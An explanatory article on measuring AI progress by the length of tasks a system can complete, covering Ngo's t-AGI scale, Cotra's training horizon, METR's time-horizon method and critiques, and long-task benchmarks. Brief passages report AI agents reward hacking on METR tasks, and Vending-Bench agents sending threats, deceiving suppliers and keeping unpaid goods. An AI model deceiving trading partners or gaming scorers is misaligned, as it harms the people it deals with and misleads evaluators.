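# Defining AGI by the Length of the Tasks a System Can Do

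## What does it mean to rank an AI system by task length?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive work, but researchers have never agreed on a threshold for it. Ranking systems by task length is one way to compare them without deciding whether each one is AGI. The ranking depends on how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a system can do. A system that can do ten-minute tasks ranks above one that can do only ten-second tasks.

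The best-known version of this idea is the t-AGI framework, which Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, set out in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR introduced a closely related measure, the "time horizon".

A single threshold fits AI systems badly because their abilities are uneven. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when Ngo wrote, probably knew things about lidar (ranging by laser) that a lidar specialist did not. But Ngo noted in the discussion under his post that the AI of the day could not finish a long video game or spend a month planning an event, both of which a college graduate can do without training. Calling such a system either general or not general ignores one of these facts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this uneven profile "jagged".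 Ngo thought a yes-or-no threshold becomes less useful as systems approach it, and he proposed a continuous scale that compares them with humans given limited time.

### Ngo's scale

A system counts as a *t-AGI*, in Ngo's definition, if "on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t" for the job. The letter t can stand for any length of time, so the definition yields a whole series of levels. A 1-minute AGI outdoes most experts who have a minute, and a 1-day AGI outdoes most experts who have a day. Ngo illustrated six of them:

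| Level | Some of the things the system must do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions; recognise objects in images; foresee what happens when someone pushes a string |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video; blur part of a picture in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sit exams; write short articles; diagnose patients or give legal opinions |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal; develop a new app; review a scientific paper |
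| 1 month | Found a startup; write an operating system; make a new scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The scale stops at a year because Ngo held that longer projects nearly always split into smaller parts. One reader objected that some tasks, such as becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch, take more than a year and don't split. An AI that could do every existing profession but could not learn a new one would still leave work for humans. Ngo's list partly answers this objection by putting proficiency in a new field at the 1-month level, but it has no obvious place for skills that take a person a decade.

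In this definition, t is the time given to the human competitor, which is slightly different from the length of the task. In an exchange under the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave two examples of one-month tasks. One was summarising a 10,000-page book, which he said AI might soon manage, if it could not already. The other was a month of original research on a new kind of lidar, which he thought language models would never be able to do. Ngo agreed that AI would soon summarise books passably, but he expected it to take much longer to beat the summary a median expert could write in a month. So a system that completes a month-long job is not a 1-month AGI unless its result is better than what the expert produces in that time.

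Byrnes argued more broadly that it matters a great deal what the human does during the month, and that following a long plot is very different from building up a web of new concepts. Ngo granted that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, claiming only that it would become able to do them closer together than one would otherwise expect. This is an empirical bet, and the usefulness of the whole scale depends on it. If a system could do half of all one-month tasks and almost none of the rest, we would learn little from its position on the scale.

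Ngo attached several clarifications to the definition.

The definition compares a system with experts because most people have almost no experience of most tasks, so "better than most humans at chess" is hardly a well-defined standard. Ngo doubted that the exact cut-off for an expert would make much difference. Byrnes pointed out that a chess grandmaster with one second to look at a board would easily beat GPT-4, and that the physicist Edward Witten could give snap answers about string theory far beyond any AI of the time. Their one second of thought draws on decades of learning, but t counts only the second. Byrnes suggested a rule that the human starts the task knowing only what is widely available on the internet. Ngo replied that questions tailored to one expert's private knowledge are cherry-picked, though he was fairly uncertain about this. His definition requires a system to beat experts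 only on most tasks, so a system can lose to the grandmaster and to Witten and still be a 1-second AGI, as long as such cases are a minority. Nobody has drawn up the list of cognitive tasks needed to count that minority.

The definition limits the human's time but not the AI's time or computing power. Ngo left aside how many copies of a system run on a task, and for how long. He suggested that the principled question would be what fraction of the world's computing power the task needs, but he expected this to matter rarely. He thought that in most cases a system either can't do the task at all or can do it with a negligible fraction.

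Ngo expected the first 100t-AGIs to be far better than any human at tasks that take only time t. For example, the first system to reach the 100-minute level should already be far better than everyone at one-minute tasks. A system's level is therefore the longest task length at which it outperforms most experts, and its lead should be much larger on much shorter tasks.

Ngo added a second number to describe systems beyond any single human. A *(t,n)-AGI* outperforms any group of n people working together on a task for time t. For example, a (1 day, 10)-AGI would outperform any team of ten people given a day. This standard is stricter than the original even when n = 1, because the system must beat any person rather than most experts. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity cooperating for a year. A 1-year AGI can replace nearly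 any expert but may still be far from matching a large company, let alone a civilisation.

In May 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, were close to being 1-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He did not run a test to establish this. He had come up with the framework two years earlier and thought it had described events well since then, but he warned readers of a selection effect, because he would not have published it if it had fitted badly. The post also lists dated predictions, which can be checked against events, unlike his placement of existing systems.

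### An earlier "horizon": the cost of training

The word "horizon" had a different meaning in the AI forecasting literature before Ngo's post. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, traces the first discussion of horizons it knows of to Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She based her guess of how much computation that would take on the human brain and the evolution that produced it.

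One input to her estimate was the *effective horizon length*, the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in "subjective seconds". Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, explains in its guide to the report that a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words of text.

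The horizon enters her formula for the cost of training as a plain multiplier:

training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. K and α are constants that describe how data needs grow with model size, so K·P^α is the number of horizon-long samples used in training. If feedback takes a thousand times longer to arrive, training takes a thousand times more computation.

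Cotra worked through the case of a model that learns to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She set H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, F at 10^11, K at 1,700 and α at 0.8. With three billion parameters, her lower bound, the product comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations, which she priced at $200 million. (The line printed in the report has 10^11 in the place of the parameter count. That would make the total some seventeen times larger, so the figure of three billion must be the one she used.)

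For a transformative model, the choice of the horizon H mattered more than almost anything else. Cotra considered any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the training computation was 10^31 operations with a short horizon (median about half a minute), and 3 × 10^34 with a medium horizon of about nine hours. With a long horizon of about a year it was 10^38, ten million times the short-horizon estimate.

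She took the long case seriously because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Humans got that ability from natural selection, which gets feedback only once per generation, after months or years. But she also listed ways developers might manage with shorter tasks, for instance if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones. In the comments on Ngo's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, called this a crux of his disagreement with Cotra. He expected training mostly on short tasks, with a little fine-tuning on longer ones, to be enough. The other half of Cotra's forecast was the growth in available computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays a finding that she had underestimated its yearly rate.

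Cotra's horizon and Ngo's t can differ widely for the same piece of work. A customer-service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra guessed that the effective horizon for learning to handle one would be much shorter, since much of the training goes into producing sensible English, where feedback comes with almost every word. OpenAI's system for the computer game Dota learned to beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, though a match takes about twenty. Cotra's horizon describes a training problem and the computation needed to solve it, while Ngo's t describes how a finished system compares with people, however its developers trained it. The two are related, because one of Ngo's reasons for expecting long tasks to be difficult is the extra computation that Cotra had modelled.

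### Four quantities that readers confuse

A statement such as "this model has a two-hour horizon" could refer to at least four different lengths, which can vary independently.

**Human time for the task** is how long a skilled person needs to do the work, and it is the only one of the four that METR uses in its measurements. METR has people attempt its tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then finds the task duration at which an *agent* has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a code editor. The duration is a gauge of the task's difficulty, and does not measure how long the agent takes.

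**The AI's running time.** According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and revise. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. METR does not publish running times, because they depend heavily on the set-up and on the company that hosts the model. Ngo's definition sets no limit on running time. He told Byrnes that the whole point of the framework was to compare what an AI can do in any amount of time with what a human can do in a limited amount. A system that needed a week to outdo experts with an hour would still qualify for the 1-hour level.

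Current models can take in very long documents, but METR does not count reading a huge archive as a long task, even though a person would need months for it. Many people could divide up the search for one fact in ten million words and work at the same time. The same is true of a thousand separate maths problems of an hour each, which METR counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where every repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Ngo's definition does not explicitly exclude work that can be divided up, which is why he and Byrnes could argue over the 10,000-page book.

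**Time without supervision.** News reports often present a time horizon as the period for which an AI can work alone. A note on the limitations of METR's paper, written by one of its main authors and published by METR (2026), rejects this reading. The horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. How long people leave an AI to work alone depends on their trust and habits as well as on the model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest stretches of work before Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. For comparison, METR estimated the horizon of one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Anthropic found that the stretches lengthened smoothly from one model release to the next, and inferred that existing models could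 already work with more autonomy than their users allowed them. Unsupervised time can also be much longer than the tasks themselves. A program that checks a mailbox once a minute can run unwatched for a year, though each check is a task of a few seconds.

Ngo's levels and METR's measurements both use human time, but a two-hour horizon in METR's sense does not make a system a 2-hour AGI. Ngo requires a system to do better work than most experts on most kinds of cognitive tasks. METR measures whether an agent succeeds, usually at a 50% rate, and mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In 2025, when the best system had a horizon of roughly an hour, Epoch AI asked why billions of people were still writing emails, most of which take less than an hour. Epoch AI allows that people may have been making too little use of the AI they had. But Ngo's 1-hour level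 includes most tasks in white-collar jobs, so a system that had reached it would have been able to take over much more than email.

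## How is a time horizon measured?

To measure a time horizon, METR needs a set of tasks, the time each one takes a human, and an agent's success rate on each. It fits a curve of success rate against human time and reads the horizon off the curve. METR published the method in March 2025 and has since changed the tasks twice, so there are three suites: TH1 (March 2025), TH1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026). The same model can have a different horizon on each suite.

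### The tasks

The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST, a set of software tasks on which METR had already timed people, supplied 97. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take a skilled person from one minute to about 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 for the weak models of 2019 to 2022, and these take a person between one and thirty seconds.

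One of these short tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and it takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. In a 56-minute task, the agent must work out from sample files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the agent must write code for a graphics processor so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

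Every task comes with written instructions, any files the agent needs, and a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues wanted tasks that resemble paid work and, unlike the makers of some other benchmarks, did not pick them for being hard for AI. They keep most of the tasks private so that developers do not train on them, by accident or on purpose. Some tasks are near-copies of each other, such as building a 3×3 and a 5×5 crossword. METR groups these into families and gives large families less weight, so that being good at crosswords does not raise an agent's score too much.

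### The human times

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For TH1 it used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one tester succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4).

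METR does not count failed attempts towards a task's length. This leaves out nearly half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, since only 286 of 558 succeeded. If two testers finish a task in three hours and two others give up, METR records a three-hour task. When it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking that the task worked. This applies to 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

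### The agent's runs

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions) and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the larger test set, up to a limit on time and on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), for a total of about a thousand runs.

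An agent may pass a task by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work, a form of cheating called reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs by hand, by keyword search and with language models, and several people review each flagged run before METR changes its score. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens, because an agent that runs out may fail a task it could have done. The runs take a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the testing software breaks and some tasks need repair.

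### The curve

METR now has a length and a set of passes and failures for each task. For each agent it fits a logistic curve:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty, and each doubling lowers the log-odds by β. α is the agent's log-odds on a task of one time unit, such as one minute, and a higher α moves the whole curve up.

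When p is 50%, the odds are even and the left-hand side is zero. So log₂ t = α/β, and

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

Here is an example with invented data. Suppose an agent makes six runs on each of four tasks:

| Human time for the task | log₂ of the minutes | Successful runs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 5 of 6 |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 1 of 6 |

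The best-fitting curve has α ≈ 2.8 and β ≈ 0.56. The ratio α/β is 5, so the 50% horizon is 2⁵ = 32 minutes, although none of the four tasks takes 32 minutes. For the 80% horizon, the left-hand side becomes ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which gives about six minutes. This horizon is shorter because the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in METR's real data, where 80% horizons are roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

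The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests. Testers use it to estimate a question's difficulty from which pupils answer it correctly. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so it can express an agent's ability in minutes and hours.

To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples its task families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve each time. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

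An agent with a 50% success rate tends to succeed on every run of some tasks and fail on every run of others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the agents. If runs were independent, about 60% of the agent-task pairs should have had the same result in every run, but 83% did. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks.

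### Results and doubling times

The table shows selected results. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, and the three oldest values are rounded point estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval | Suite | Published before the March 2026 correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | TH1 | Yes |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | – | TH1 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | – | TH1 | Yes |
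| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | TH1.1 | Yes |
| o3 | 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | TH1.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | TH1.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | TH1.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | TH1.1 | No |
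| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | lower bound only | TH1.1 | No |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation of its fits. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a curve's parameters from becoming extreme. Too strong a penalty flattens the curve, and for an agent that passes most tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. That would explain why the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models, by up to 20%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14 and a half hours to about 12.

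To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In March 2025, the fitted line showed that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

For TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to Inspect, a testing framework built by the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

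The new suite lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. It raised GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, from 289 minutes to 320. The trend therefore became steeper, as these doubling times from before the March correction show:

| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with TH1 values for the three oldest models) |
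| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and random noise, and only a small part to the new framework. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A doubling time therefore depends partly on the task suite. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth, though METR had tested no stronger model in between.

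### How solid are the horizons?

Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons in October 2026 from METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They questioned the formula's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They replaced log₂ t with a spline, a flexible curve that never falls as human time increases and is the same for all the AIs. In a second version, they used item response theory more fully, inferring each task's hidden difficulty from its human time, its family and which AIs solved it.

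They then fitted each version on four-fifths of the task families and checked its predictions on the rest, rotating until they had tested every family. Both versions beat the straight-line fit on all 12 accuracy measures. That straight-line fit, a variant from a METR research note, gives all AIs the same slope β and did better than METR's headline formula on every measure but one.

The new curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take a person longer are barely harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a modest gain in ability, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one, even though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

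The new estimates differ substantially from METR's for AIs that METR places between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Estimates for the other AIs differ less. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each AI's fitted ability directly, without converting it to human time, and rescaled it, the chart nearly matched METR's. METR's fit may therefore track general ability on the suite better than it tracks the time horizon as defined. This supports the exponential trend but makes claims such as "this model can do 10-minute tasks" less trustworthy.

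The human times are another source of error, because METR's analysis treats each task length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added the uncertainty in those times to the calculation:

- The confidence intervals of the horizons became 14% wider.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.
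- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, which would cause such an error. The long tasks would then look too short, the newest models' measured horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

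### Why values above 16 hours became unreliable

Estimating a time horizon requires tasks that the agent passes and tasks that it fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explained that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of the upper limit of the model's ability.

Suppose a stronger agent attempts each of the four invented tasks from before six times and passes 6, 6, 5 and 4 runs. It passes more than half its runs even on the longest task, so the curve crosses 50% beyond that task's length, at about seven hours. One more success on the longest task would raise its horizon to about 21 hours. For the weaker agent, the same extra success would raise the horizon only from 32 to 45 minutes. When an agent's horizon is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite, a single run can triple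 that horizon, and so can a reviewer's decision about whether that run was cheating.

TH1.1 is also weakest on long tasks. Its longest take about 30 hours, and METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 have estimated lengths. The larger suite at first reduced the uncertainty, as the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end was about five and a half times the estimate.

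Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by the time she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Neither did her colleague David Rein, whom Lee quoted as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but METR could not say by how much. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

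On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the TH1.1 chart, and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The jump from 12 hours to "at least 16" is therefore a poor measure of how much better the newer model was.

### TH2

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on a separate group of tasks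 that depend on judgment.

Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but their lengths are harder to measure. Timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks would be slow and expensive, and many of them would probably fail. In TH1.1, METR already relied on estimates for the lengths of 26 of its 31 longest tasks. The more a suite depends on estimates, the more ErnestScribbler's point about systematic error matters. If experts consistently guess twice the true time for long tasks, the measured horizons of the strongest agents will be about double what they should be. If they overestimate only the longest tasks, the doubling time will be wrong too.

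Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that, even with accurate task lengths, the relation between human time and difficulty for an AI may bend again beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight-line fit would not reveal the bend. They propose publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time with every time horizon, so that readers can see where longer tasks are harder.

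Doubling times depend on the task suite and period used to calculate them. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original chart, but the original paper found seven months for 2019–2025. Four months is closer to the TH1.1 figure of 131 days for models since 2023.

### How a time horizon differs from t-AGI

Kwa and colleagues name Ngo's proposal as a forerunner of their measure, together with Cotra's work on the cost of training. The two measures differ in more than their tasks and their standard of success:

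| | t-AGI | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score |
| What the human does | Works for a fixed time t | Works as fast as possible, and the time taken sets the length of the task |
| What the AI must do | Better work than most experts | Pass the scoring program in half its attempts |
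| What a human failure does | Makes the experts easier to beat | Drops out of the task's length |
| How the level is found | No agreed test exists | A fitted curve, with a confidence interval |

The choice of tasks matters most when measuring a time horizon. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an agent with a two-hour horizon in software may have a far shorter horizon in other fields, or a longer one.

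On a single software task, it is less clear which standard is stricter. An agent that succeeds half the time does worse than experts on a task that nearly all of them can finish. But METR's testers failed almost half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so on the hardest of these, an agent with a 50% success rate might already do better than most of the people METR hired. METR's method does not show this because it never compares the agent's success rate with the human one.

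The two measures also differ on tasks far shorter than the system's level, where Ngo expected a t-AGI to be well ahead of every human. If an agent's 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon, β is about 0.6. Such an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes should pass about 98% of one-minute tasks, but pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure whether it did them better than the best human would have.

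## Why would longer tasks be harder for an AI?

METR's curve is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for an AI. This isn't true of all machines. A calculator does its thousandth sum as reliably as its first, though a person would need hours to get that far.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo gave several reasons to expect longer tasks to be harder for AI systems. He called them intuitions and offered no measurements. The main one is that long tasks require *coherence*, which means keeping to one goal and plan and staying consistent with earlier steps. He thinks this is very difficult because humans still struggle with it, despite what he assumes was strong evolutionary pressure to be good at it.

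Language models have a further difficulty because developers train them mostly on text that people wrote. A model working as an agent reads the record of its own earlier actions before each new step, and that record may soon stop resembling anything in its training data. Ngo thought coherence had been a major bottleneck for language models because longer episodes differ more from the training data.

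He also argued that long tasks are harder to train on because they take more computation, as Cotra had modelled, and more real time. A developer who waits a month to find out whether an attempt succeeded gathers far less data than one who finds out in a minute. Ngo added that current architectures might be bad at long tasks, but he gave this little weight because he expected the problem to be fixed.

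These reasons concern the number of steps an AI takes and the length of the episodes it trains on. The time a person would need matters only to the extent that it correlates with these.

### Recovering from mistakes

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, but a mistake doesn't have to make it fail. An agent that makes a mistake every 20 steps will make about five in a 100-step task, and it can still finish if it notices and fixes them all. METR's time horizons already reflect this ability to recover, because METR scores the final result rather than the steps leading to it.

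METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* examines 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In 12 of the GPT-4 failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had not worked, compared with two of the o1 failures. The number of runs in which the agent gave up too early rose from 8 to 16. The two samples are not directly comparable because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The researchers also noticed that agents still struggled in "messier" settings without clear feedback, which an agent needs to find and repair its mistakes.

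Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous AI, describes experiments that gave models the necessary knowledge and a plan, so that only the execution could go wrong. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps. When Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, reasoned before answering, it stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn. This suggests that reasoning helps a model withstand its own errors, although asking a model to reconsider can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

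### Running a shop for months

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tries to separate the length of a task from the difficulty of its steps by having AI agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the cash, and each of these steps is easy. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and look them up.

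Each model made five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the simulation played it for five hours. The table shows some of the results. Net worth includes cash and unsold stock.

| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run | Simulated days until sales stopped | Simulated days until memory filled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
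| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Sales continued to the end (day 67) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |

In one of the best runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its average daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human player had missed. But every model had runs that failed, usually in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. It then got an error message, at which point a person would have checked again later.

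The agents strayed from the task. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed and, when the simulation kept charging a $2 fee, reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank to one second. In another run, o3-mini wrote its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped trading for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

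These runs fit Ngo's idea of drift. After a few strange emails, the agent's history is the story of a collapsing business, and a system trained to continue text may continue that story. Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation, but they tested a rival one, that agents fail when their memory fills up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day memory filled up was only 0.167, though nine averages are too few to prove much. Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory, and the agents with more memory did worse.

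The experiment also shows how much computation and time it takes to practise long tasks. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours, so ten thousand practice runs would use about 250 billion tokens. A simulator can compress months of trading into hours, but a developer can't speed up real suppliers in the same way.

The original models are now out of date, and Andon Labs has retired the original test. In its replacement, Vending-Bench 2, agents run the business for a full simulated year and are scored on the money they have at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists the added difficulties, including suppliers who act against the agent's interests, refund demands, and late or failed deliveries. Deliveries had derailed the 2025 agents. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page with an average of $15,515, followed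 by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. An agent that abandoned the business after a few months would be unlikely to earn that much, so today's best agents probably recover from such trouble far more often. They still earn much less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make.

It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap is due to poor coherence. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, points out that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. All three models in that test deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol, which earned the most, kept goods it had not paid for. The score therefore depends on a model's commercial skill and what it will do for money, as well as whether it can keep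 to a plan for a year.

### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Vending-Bench runs differ so much from one another that it is natural to ask whether agents fail in a consistent way or at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put this question to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

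error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an error-incoherence of zero.

Suppose a coding test scores a model's bug fix as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the model's fixes pass in nine runs out of ten. The average score is 0.9, so bias² is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Variance makes up 90% of the total error of 0.1, so the error-incoherence is 90%. If the fixes never passed, bias² would be 1, and both the variance and the error-incoherence would be zero. High error-incoherence therefore means that the model mostly fails at things it can also get right, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails.

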